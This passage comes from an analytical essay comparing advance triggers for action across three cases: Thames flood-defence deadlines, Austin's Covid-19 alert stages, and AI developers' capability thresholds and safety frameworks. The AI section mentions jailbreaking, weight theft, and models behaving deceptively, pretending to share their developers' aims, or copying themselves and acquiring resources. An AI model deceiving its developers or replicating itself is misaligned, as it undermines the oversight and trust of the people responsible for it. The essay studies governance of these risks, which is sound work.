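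The 2023 update brought the first upstream raising forward by 15 years, from 2065 to 2050. The review had found no statistically significant increase in the number of closures, so a rise in closures did not prompt the change. Only three years had more than ten closures, though one of them, from mid-2013 to mid-2014, had 50. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, a reposted press article, counts 74 closures in the whole of the 2010s, an average of about seven a year, which alone would have given officials no reason to hurry.

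The new date came from a model that the Agency and the University of Southampton used to simulate many possible futures, varying sea level, storm surges, river flow and forecast accuracy. Brand and Haigh describe it in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. The simulations also included tidal cycles lasting several years, because closures would pass the limit sooner when a cycle peaked. Brand and Haigh helped to build the tool, so their praise for it is not independent. But it did warn the Agency decades earlier than the closure record probably would have.

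This makes the plan depend more on forecasts than the word "trigger" suggests. The Agency acts on a forecast of when a threshold will be crossed, and uses monitoring to correct that forecast. This seems reasonable for tides, which scientists understand well, but how fast the ice sheets will melt is much less certain.

In 2012 the Agency had favoured upgrading the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, near Dartford. By 2023 the costs and benefits of the options were closer together, so its update kept all of them under consideration. Downstream, the Agency kept the 2040 deadline but raised its estimate of the planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Planning would therefore have to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035, even with no time allowed for construction.

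The Agency had planned to publish this update in 2022 but published it in April 2023, a little over two years after the monitoring results. Since the checks are five years apart, a change in the estuary could take about seven years to lead to a new deadline.

### A possible earlier end for the Barrier

The next check of the indicators was due in 2025. According to the update log of the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), the Agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review on 6 August 2026. Such a review can change the deadlines. The next full update of the plan is due to start by 2030.

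Later that month, The Greenwich Wire relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior Agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The gates were closing more often than expected, and the officials forecast 50 closures a year by 2035. They also said a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. Publicly, the Agency replied only that it was assessing options, including upgrading or replacing the Barrier.

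If the officials are right about when a new barrier will be needed and how long it will take to build, the decision date falls between 2020 and 2030. A choice made in 2040 would produce a new barrier in 2070, leaving London to rely on a worn-out one for 10 to 20 years. However, 30 years is the top of their range for construction time, and upgrading the existing Barrier might be quicker.

The Agency calculated the 2070 deadline from the height of storm tides, whereas the officials' warning is about wear. London needs a replacement or upgrade by whichever date comes first. In the reposted article, Haigh said that the Barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035 if the Agency kept closing it for river floods. If the Agency stopped those closures, improved its forecasts and at some point raised London's walls, he was fairly confident that the Barrier could last until 2050 or 2060,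 which is still at least ten years before the official date.

The forecast of an average of 50 closures a year by 2035 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. If it is right, the upstream walls will be 15 years late. The forecast may be based on the Agency continuing to use the Barrier for river floods, in which case the change planned for 2035 would allow some more time for the walls.

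### Why triggers are workable on the Thames

Sea level rises slowly enough for planners to make corrections. At 3.6 millimetres a year, it rises less than 2 centimetres between five-yearly reviews, while the first raising of the upstream defences adds 50 centimetres. The Agency can miss a change at one review and still respond at the next, provided enough lead time remains. This would be much harder if the threat doubled between reviews.

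With more than a century of data from Southend, researchers could separate the lasting rise in sea level from the effects of weather and slow tidal cycles. This is harder with a shorter or noisier record. Over 30 years, 93 percent of the river flows that the Agency analysed had increased, but it could not tell whether this was a lasting change or chance.

The plan also assigns responsibility for acting on the results. The Agency runs the Barrier, monitors the indicators and publishes the deadlines, and its list of outcomes names an organisation for most tasks. This makes it hard for a council that misses the 2030 deadline for its riverside plan to deny responsibility.

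Finally, the Agency wants the right to the land needed for every option until it chooses one. It has marked out areas of interest of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach. This could be expensive because demand for land along the estuary is very high, but allowing suitable temporary uses would reduce the cost. If developers covered both sites with housing before 2040, even a perfectly timed decision to build a new barrier would be of little use.

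### Walls that the Agency does not own

The plan is weakest where the Agency depends on others to do the work. The Agency maintains only 12 percent of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39 percent by length. Companies, councils and private landowners are responsible for the rest, including most of the walls through central London, whose deadline is now 15 years earlier.

In London, an 1879 Act lets the Environment Agency maintain a neglected defence itself and charge the owner. Outside London, the Agency has no express power to force an owner to do the work. When it updated the plan in 2023, its partners complained that their roles were unclear. The Agency gave itself until 2025, 13 years after the government approved the plan, to set out owners' legal responsibilities and explain how they could raise their walls. A joint plan for raising the defences is not due until 2030, which leaves ten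 years to finish the first downstream stage.

Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some in the Agency doubt that raising the defences upstream is feasible, because it would involve so many landowners. If they can't be raised, the Barrier will have to close more often and will wear out sooner. Delays by many small landowners could then bring forward the most expensive decision in the plan.

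Maintenance has slipped slightly too. In the 2021 review, 97.5 percent of the fixed defences met their target condition, down from 98.6 percent five years earlier and just below the 98 percent goal. Most were still in good condition, but they seemed to be deteriorating faster than the Agency expected. This matters for the timing because the thresholds are based on the existing walls performing as designed.

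The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50 percent more than in 2012. According to Rosanes, officials now think replacing the Barrier alone could cost at least £20 billion, and nobody has settled how to pay for it. The investment strategy was due by 2025, but in 2026 the Agency was still exploring ways to fund the work.

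## Covid-19 alert stages and a threat that doubles in days

Health officials in Austin, Texas, had much less time to react than the Environment Agency has on the Thames. At the end of 2021, Covid-19 admissions to the city's hospitals more than doubled in about a week.

Starting in May 2020, Austin used a staged alert system in which officials tightened their advice and restrictions when hospital admissions passed preset thresholds. Its experience is a good test of whether triggers can work against exponential growth, in which a threat multiplies by the same factor in each equal period.

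### Choosing what to watch

About 2.2 million people live in the Austin metropolitan area. In spring 2020, a task force of elected leaders, health officials, hospital managers and scientists agreed that hospitals must not be overwhelmed and that the most damaging restrictions should be as brief as possible.

The signpost was the number of new Covid-19 patients admitted to the area's hospitals each day, averaged over seven days. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, a pilot study for the city, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) explain that they preferred admissions to the figures on most public dashboards because confirmed cases rose and fell with the supply of tests, and deaths came too late. Averaging over a week evened out chance variation and the weekly rhythm of hospital reporting, but the average crossed a trigger a few days after the daily figures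 did.

Yang, Sürer and colleagues turned the pilot into a full system in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (2021). They also considered the total number of patients in hospital, but that depends on how long people stay as well as how fast the virus is spreading. Most public dashboards did not show daily admissions, so Austin had to gather and publish the figures itself.

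### Finding the trigger values

The researchers built a simulation of the epidemic in which people of different ages and risk levels catch the virus, infect others and sometimes need hospital care. They fitted it to Austin's hospital records from February to October 2020, a period that included a stay-at-home order, a reopening and a summer surge. This let them estimate how much each stage would slow the virus.

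| Stage | Example measures | People each case infects | Begins above (daily admissions) | Assumed cost of one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Advice on masks and distancing | 2.29 | – | 1 |
| Yellow | Mask mandate, some limits on indoor dining | 1.87 | 10 | 10 |
| Orange | No indoor dining, no medium or large gatherings | 1.45 | 20 | 100 |
| Red | Stay-at-home order | 1.02 | 120 | 1,000 |

The infection figures assume that nobody is immune yet, so in practice the red stage would shrink the epidemic once enough people had recovered.

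The tipping point was the number of intensive care beds. Austin's hospitals estimated that they could take 1,500 Covid-19 patients, including 331 in intensive care, and intensive care was likely to fill up first. The hospitals could convert ordinary beds for intensive care, but they did not have enough specialist nurses and doctors to staff them.

The researchers then searched for the trigger values with the lowest expected cost over the 12 months from October 2020. They accepted only values that kept intensive care within its limit in at least 95 percent of 300 simulated epidemics. Each stage had to last at least two weeks, and the value that started it also ended it when admissions fell. The researchers found triggers of 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. When they tested these on 300 new simulations, intensive care ran out of beds in 2.7 percent of them.

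The result depends on the assumption that a day of stay-at-home orders is ten times worse than a day without indoor dining, a ratio nobody measured. Because the model treats red days as so much worse than orange ones, its best plan is to enter orange early and stay there. On 1 January 2021, 85 percent of the simulated epidemics were in orange and the rest in red.

The choice of tipping point matters even more, because a trigger can meet its designers' goal and still permit a great deal of harm. In the pilot study, the optimised rule kept the hospitals from overflowing but still led to an expected 2,929 deaths by September 2021. An indefinite lockdown would have held deaths to about 81, but would have required 555 days of lockdown. Duque and colleagues say that they did not design the rule to minimise deaths.

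### Comparing the rules

Yang and colleagues used the simulated Austin to compare their triggers with four alternatives, including one based on France's national alert system and one that the Harvard Global Health Institute had proposed for reopening schools and businesses.

| Rule | Signal for the red stage | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
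| Optimised, yellow and red only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised for total hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| French | Covid-19 patients in 60% of intensive care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French rule led to more days in lockdown than the optimised rule and a much higher chance of overfull hospitals. It triggers a lockdown only once 199 people are in intensive care. By then many others are already infected and will need a bed in the following weeks, so the lockdown starts too late to protect the hospitals and has to last longer. The Harvard rule triggers a lockdown early enough, but leads to four more weeks in red than the optimised rule.

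This comparison favours the optimised triggers, since the researchers tested them in the same model used to find them. They also simplified the French system, which was based on infections as well as intensive care. Counting only red days leaves out time spent in orange. The table is better evidence that a late signpost does harm than that 120 was the right number.

### The winter of 2020

In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues reran the model and concluded that the orange and red stages had to start sooner. The sea wall in the earlier examples stayed the same height while the water rose, but Austin's tipping point fell by about 40 percent within months. If the city had kept its old trigger, it would have entered the orange and red stages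 too late.

City officials feared losing public trust, so they didn't announce the change until admissions were climbing again. According to Community Impact's *Austin and Travis County move to Stage 4 coronavirus risk* (2020), they then lowered the trigger for Stage 4, the equivalent of orange, from 40 admissions a day to 30. The trigger for Stage 5, the equivalent of red, was 50. In the pilot study, 50 was an example of an arbitrary trigger that would add more than 150 days of lockdown. But the triggers in that study were meant to protect some 3,240 hospital beds of all kinds, while the city was now trying to protect 200 intensive care beds.

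Community Impact's *Travis County at risk of entering Stage 5 under COVID-19 guidelines* (2020) reported a seven-day average of 32 on 2 December and 40 on 10 December. Mark Escott, the area's interim health authority, warned that the average could reach Stage 5 levels as early as the following week. It passed 50 on 21 December, and Austin declared Stage 5 two days later, according to KVUE's *Austin enters final Stage 5 in risk-based coronavirus guidelines*.

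The number of patients in intensive care peaked on 12 January 2021, just below the limit of 200. If the defence counts as working once intensive care stops filling up, the lead time was about 22 days. Officials used only two of those days to decide. Most of the rest was probably the delay between infection and serious illness, which they could not shorten. The warning was barely long enough, and it would probably have been too short if the city had waited for 120 admissions.

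It is harder to say how much Stage 5 contributed to the turn. The model's red stage is a stay-at-home order, whereas the local radio station KUT (2020) described the city's stages as a guide for suggesting measures to the public. People may also have become more careful when they saw the hospitals filling up, whatever stage the city declared.

By 22 March 2021, Travis County, which includes Austin, had reported 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. The figure was 120 in Houston's county, 143 in Dallas's and 162 in San Antonio's. Austin's hospital region also spent the fewest days that winter, of the 22 in Texas, under state limits on businesses and non-urgent surgery. These are good results, but the death rates are not adjusted for differences in age, income or type of work. Escott and Austin's mayor, Steve Adler, also co-wrote the paper, so it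 is partly the city's assessment of itself.

### Why acting within days was enough, and when it was not

Austin could react quickly because it checked its signpost every day and had nothing to build. The stages and their trigger values were already public, so officials did not have to debate them during a surge. They could also undo a mistake. A false alarm in Austin would mean a few weeks of unnecessary restrictions, whereas one on the Thames could leave London with an expensive barrier it did not yet need. When a response is this easy to reverse, it is reasonable to set the trigger low and accept some false alarms.

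The later waves left less time to act. During the Delta wave in August 2021, the city declared Stage 5 after several days above the threshold, when the average had already reached 67 admissions a day, according to CultureMap Austin's *Austin officially moves back to Stage 5 risk level for COVID-19*. By then the trigger ranged from 50 to 90 admissions a day, depending on how fast they were rising. If sea-level rise were accelerating, its trigger would also need to depend on the rate of rise.

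Admissions rose even faster in the Omicron wave. KVUE reported that the average rose from 16 just before Christmas 2021 to 36 on 28 December, and the city moved to Stage 4 the next day. The average was above 50 by 31 December, but officials declared Stage 5 only around 6 January, according to Community Impact's *Austin-Travis County shifts into Stage 5 coronavirus risk* (2022). In December 2020, officials had decided two days after the average crossed 50, when it had reached about 54. At the pace of late December 2021, a six-day delay was enough for admissions to double. Many hospital staff were also off sick, so capacity was falling as demand rose.

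The measures had also become weaker. Stage 5 now meant asking vaccinated people to wear masks around other households and to avoid risky activities. Adler admitted that everyone was tired. A trigger set for a stay-at-home order comes too late if people will accept only advice about masks, because the weaker measure has to start earlier. The city also didn't always have the power to act. In May 2020 the state of Texas had forced it to relax its first lockdown.

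Even daily data could be unreliable. *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 staged alert system*, a later analysis, considered reported cases as an additional signpost. It found that a severe freeze in February 2021 had probably distorted the case data by halting testing and reporting in the city.

The trigger's most important limit is that it came too late to start developing a vaccine. Distancing is expensive, but it is a generic defence because it slows any disease that spreads by close contact. The tailored defence was a vaccine, and in mid-2020 Duque and colleagues considered September 2021 an optimistic date for developing and distributing vaccines or treatments. A signal that comes about three weeks before hospitals fill up is too late to start work that takes a year, and it would also be too late to start work on a vaccine against an AI-assisted biological attack.

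### Britain's preparations for influenza

If the tailored defence takes too long to build after the alarm, planners may want to build it beforehand, but they then have to guess the threat. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

Britain's risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, while an outbreak of any other new disease would kill 200. Officials had based the second figure on SARS, a coronavirus disease that caused outbreaks in many countries in 2002 and 2003 but only one confirmed infection in the UK. They had no scenario for a new virus that wasn't influenza but spread as widely, as the Covid-19 virus did in 2020.

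Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that an influenza virus would almost certainly spread through the country whatever the government did, and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. Planners expected 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks. They therefore gave little thought to stopping transmission, and Britain had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand for a pandemic. Health officials did trace contacts for rarer and deadlier diseases, but planned for those separately.

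The strategy was not meant to be so narrow. It stated that it could be adapted to diseases such as SARS, and officials described the country as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But the government virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived. A plan that its owners consider generic can still rest on assumptions specific to one threat, and the only way to find out is to test it against a different one.

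There had been signs that the assumptions were weak. After SARS, British health officials recorded that tracing and quarantine had controlled outbreaks abroad without a vaccine or a rapid test. In 2017 and 2018 the World Health Organization listed coronavirus diseases among those that most urgently needed research. Dewar and colleagues would have called these signposts, but nobody had tied them to an action. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that the strategy needed a "refresh", though Hallett found that they had only minor changes in mind.

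Britain also had no trigger values like Austin's. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear idea of what it would achieve. Ministers announced the first lockdown on 23 March 2020 without having planned for it.

It is debatable how much tailoring was to blame. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told the inquiry that preparing for influenza was a smaller mistake than assuming that a pandemic could not be stopped. He had been responsible for the strategy since 2018 and had an obvious interest in blaming the doctrine he inherited, but his argument has some merit, because a plan to cope with hundreds of thousands of deaths would have been a poor defence against severe influenza too. The two mistakes were connected, however, because planners who had worked through a SARS-like pandemic would have had to consider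 large-scale tracing and quarantine.

It was also reasonable to put influenza first. Hallett accepts that it was and still is the greatest pandemic risk, and objects only to planning for it while neglecting everything else. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies office, said her staff lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. But planners can consider several scenarios without building a separate defence for each. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, thought it impossible to keep a specific response ready for every eventuality and argued for capabilities useful in many of them. He also wanted documents like the 2011 strategy to carry an expiry date, which would force a review even if no signpost had changed.

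Some of the work on a tailored response can also start before anyone knows the disease. Britain funds "hibernated" studies, research plans that scientists write in advance and can adapt to a new outbreak, which shortens the lead time. Between 2009 and January 2020 the government committed about £3.8 million to nine of them, or roughly £380,000 a year. The national survey that tracked how many people had Covid-19, which other countries came to admire, was not one of them, and statisticians had to set it up from scratch during the pandemic.

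## AI developers' capability thresholds

The Environment Agency can't delay sea-level rise while it builds a barrier, but an AI developer can hold back its own model until safeguards are ready. Since 2023, several developers have published safety frameworks in which they promise to do this, or something similar, if a model becomes dangerous enough. These frameworks are the nearest working example in AI of triggers agreed in advance.

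### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, argues for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the "tripwire", his word for a capability threshold, if it would give a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person he imagines has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

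A developer whose model reached the tripwire would have to meet two conditions. The model would have to reliably refuse to give such advice, even when a determined user tried to trick it (jailbreaking). The developer would also have to keep the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, where terrorists are very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. If the developer couldn't do both, it would not be allowed to release the model or even store it. In practice, it would have to pause development as its models approached the tripwire.

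A commitment that includes a pause can work even if the developer notices the danger late. Suppose the safeguards need another 12 months of work but the next model will reach the tripwire in six. The developer can postpone that model by six months, so that the warning time equals the lead time. But the commitment covers only that company's models. If a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime, the public still faces the threat on the original date.

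Karnofsky's tripwire is close to a tipping point, so the trigger should come earlier. He suggests a "buffer", in which the developer acts when tests suggest that a model is nearing the tripwire. The most informative test would be to ask novices to build and release a weapon with the model's help, which would be unacceptable. Researchers can instead give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, but this is slow and expensive. In 2024 most developers relied on easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't prove that it would be one.

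The right size for the buffer has proved hard to determine. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started with a sixfold margin. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise one. It also began to allow six months of model improvements between full assessments, instead of three, to give its teams time to develop better tests. The tests may well have improved, but a longer interval can also delay detection, as with Xavier's half-yearly checks.

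People who disagree about the future can support the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can support it because the safeguards would also come soon, while a sceptic can support it because they expect it to require little beyond the testing. Karnofsky adds that a company's staff can see from a commitment what they have to build and by when. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level.

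He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and hoped that auditors and eventually regulators would enforce the promises. He also thought the approach a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. Because a developer that kept its promise could fall behind one that had made none, he suggested an escape clause that would let the developer abandon the promise if a less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model.

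### What happened at the thresholds

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI applied stricter levels of protection to several new models. The table shows the first model each company placed at each level.

| Date | Model | Level | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's ASL-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Precaution | Release with new filters and tighter security |
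| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High, for biology | Precaution | Release with extra safeguards |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High, for cyberattacks | Precaution | Release with extra safeguards |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical, for cyberattacks | OpenAI declared a crossing | Release, with full cyber abilities for a few testers only |

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the third level. Anthropic's policy still required it to add the safeguards, because they applied if a model reached the threshold or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it.

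*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a TIME report that the model triggered the protections after evaluators found it might help novices build biological weapons. This account does not describe the decision as a precaution, but it is compatible with that description, since finding that a model might help is roughly the same as being unable to rule it out.

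Anthropic had the safeguards ready on the day of the release because it had started early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to begin putting them in place when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. Walker recommends this kind of advance preparation. The lead time was probably no longer than the 20 months between Anthropic's first policy and the activation, and could have been much shorter.

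Some of the new safeguards were specific to these weapons, and others were fairly general. Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that would help with these weapons. They were not meant to stop other kinds of misuse. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Two people now have to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy such a large file unnoticed. These controls would help against any threat that involves a stolen model. Karnofsky expects weight security to be useful even against risks that nobody has thought of yet.

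However, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard in the same month. The only attackers its policy had not required ASL-3 to withstand were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025 it extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but planners who relax a standard just before they have to meet it are likely to attract suspicion.

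OpenAI's framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer for its user, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution. It wrote in the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

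OpenAI made the same choice for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026, this time for cyberattacks. Outside tests suggest the decision came early. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. GPT-5.3-Codex completed about 11 steps on average and did not finish in any of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two months later, finished in two of ten attempts. Two months is a plausible estimate of how much warning the precaution gave, although the simulation covers only part of OpenAI's definition of High, which a model can also meet by finding and exploiting software flaws.

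GPT-6 Astra is the only one of the four whose developer declared that it had crossed a threshold. As Reuters reported, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

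Under OpenAI's framework as Karnofsky described it in 2024, the company could not further develop a model that still scored Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release. A Critical rating therefore does not prevent OpenAI from releasing a model if OpenAI itself judges the safeguards sufficient.

Less than seven months passed between OpenAI's first High rating for cyberattacks and its first Critical one. If the High rating had triggered work on a defence with a 12-month lead time, that defence would have been ready about five months after the Critical rating.

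Acting as a precaution makes sense here because a false alarm about a model does fairly little harm and the developer can reverse its response. Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some legitimate questions, and said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

But a precaution gives outsiders little reason to act. Anthropic (2026) had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies of the danger. Instead it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

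### Who has to prove what

Andrea Miotti objects to capability thresholds altogether. In *Taking control*, a paper addressed to Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023, he argues that they reverse the burden of proof. In nuclear power and other dangerous industries, a company has to show that its plans are safe. Under a threshold system, he writes, a developer may continue until an auditor shows that its model is already dangerous, which is too late if the danger is human extinction. He would require developers of the most powerful models to provide evidence of safety before they begin.

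The four cases only partly support this. Anthropic did not need proof that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous before adding safeguards. From October 2024, its policy required the company to show that a model was well below a threshold, which moved some of the burden of proof onto the company. OpenAI's precautions worked in a similar way.

Miotti's complaint about accountability has held up better. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided what the results meant. A company that accepts the burden of proof can still be too easily convinced by its own evidence. Karnofsky points out that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous ability, so Miotti's alternative, a strict demand for proof of safety, could stop harmless models too. How much that matters depends on how bad one thinks the worst outcome would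 be, and the two men seem to differ on this.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised not only to add safeguards but also to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording. GovAI, an AI governance institute, describes the pause commitment in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as covering both development and release.

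On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped this pledge. It argued mainly that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on with weaker protections, it said, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

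Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had expected governments to respond as models became more capable, but governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. One company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later levels alone. RAND concluded in a report on protecting model weights that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the later levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but said this would defeat the purpose.

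The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and set public safety goals that it does not regard as hard commitments. It still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the catastrophic risk. It would then delay until its own protections were as good as theirs.

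Both promises are much narrower than the old one. In the February version, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress into one, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not necessarily qualify. The promises also depend on facts about competitors that Anthropic admits it often won't be able to establish. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation that most worries Anthropic.

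Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. They also asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

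Anthropic has a good argument that a pause by one company may achieve little, but it is less clear why it had to drop the pledge when it did. The company wrote in its new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. Miotti had complained in 2023 that Anthropic's original policy already let it break its commitments if it was worried about a competitor. If so, the company could have kept the pledge and invoked that exception when it needed to, and the public would have seen which competitor prompted the decision and when.

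In London's 2023 update, the Environment Agency moved a deadline by 15 years but kept the threshold and the measure attached to it, whereas Anthropic changed the measure itself. The political objection to the Dutch plans is that a minister can relax a standard to avoid an expense. That objection is stronger for a company that can rewrite its policy with its own board's approval.

It can be hard to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists triggers that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. AI models have since done, or nearly done, everything on the list, and the post concludes that companies should now pause. But someone writing in 2020 may have been wrong about which behaviour was dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically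 requiring stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own, because it had come to believe that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify those safeguards. Such a change may be correct, but each one makes later commitments less useful to anyone planning around them.

### How far the thresholds differ

Developers' thresholds, which a government or hospital might want to use as signposts, also differ in what they measure. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three leading developers.

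| Developer and level | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
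| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |

Google defines its threshold by harm and OpenAI defines its thresholds by ability, so a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google's. Neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anthropic mentioned destructive cyberattacks in its 2025 policy, but stated that neither the threshold nor the necessary safeguards were clear. It left the category out of the February 2026 version. Version 3.4, in force since July, sets thresholds for two grades of chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research, but still none for cyberattacks.

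The omission matters because Anthropic makes some of the most capable hacking models. Its Mythos Preview captured the simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, more often than any other model Anterola and colleagues list. The company limited access to the model, but no cyber threshold in its policy required it to.

To make thresholds comparable, Anterola and colleagues propose converting them into expected harm. For each kind of attack,

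expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed and each success does $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If an AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the harm rises to $60 million, so the model adds $40 million. If the developer restricts access and this cuts misuse of the model to a twentieth of what it would be with public access, $2 million of the added harm remains.

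They apply this method to a model about as capable as Mythos Preview, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. To keep the additional harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut misuse to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion a year. These figures are very uncertain. The global estimate could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the researchers chose many of the other values for illustration. They took the $1 billion limit from a California law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. But the calculation shows that a threshold should take account of who can use a model as well as what it can do.

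They also suggest a simpler minimum that does not depend on those estimates. Every developer would have to add safeguards once a model captured the simulated network from start to finish within a fixed computing budget, which no model had done before 2026. To avoid acting on one lucky run, they require the lowest plausible success rate, calculated from a set number of attempts, to be above zero. But with the statistical method they chose, a single success in ten attempts gives a lowest plausible rate of about 0.25 percent, so one lucky run would still set off the trigger. That may be acceptable when false alarms do little harm, but developers would be unwise to rely on the rule to screen out lucky runs.

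Vague wording is a problem well beyond cyberattacks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often left it unclear who would decide. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so a large part of the weakness is not due to immature science. The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The scores also predate the change to Anthropic's pledge.

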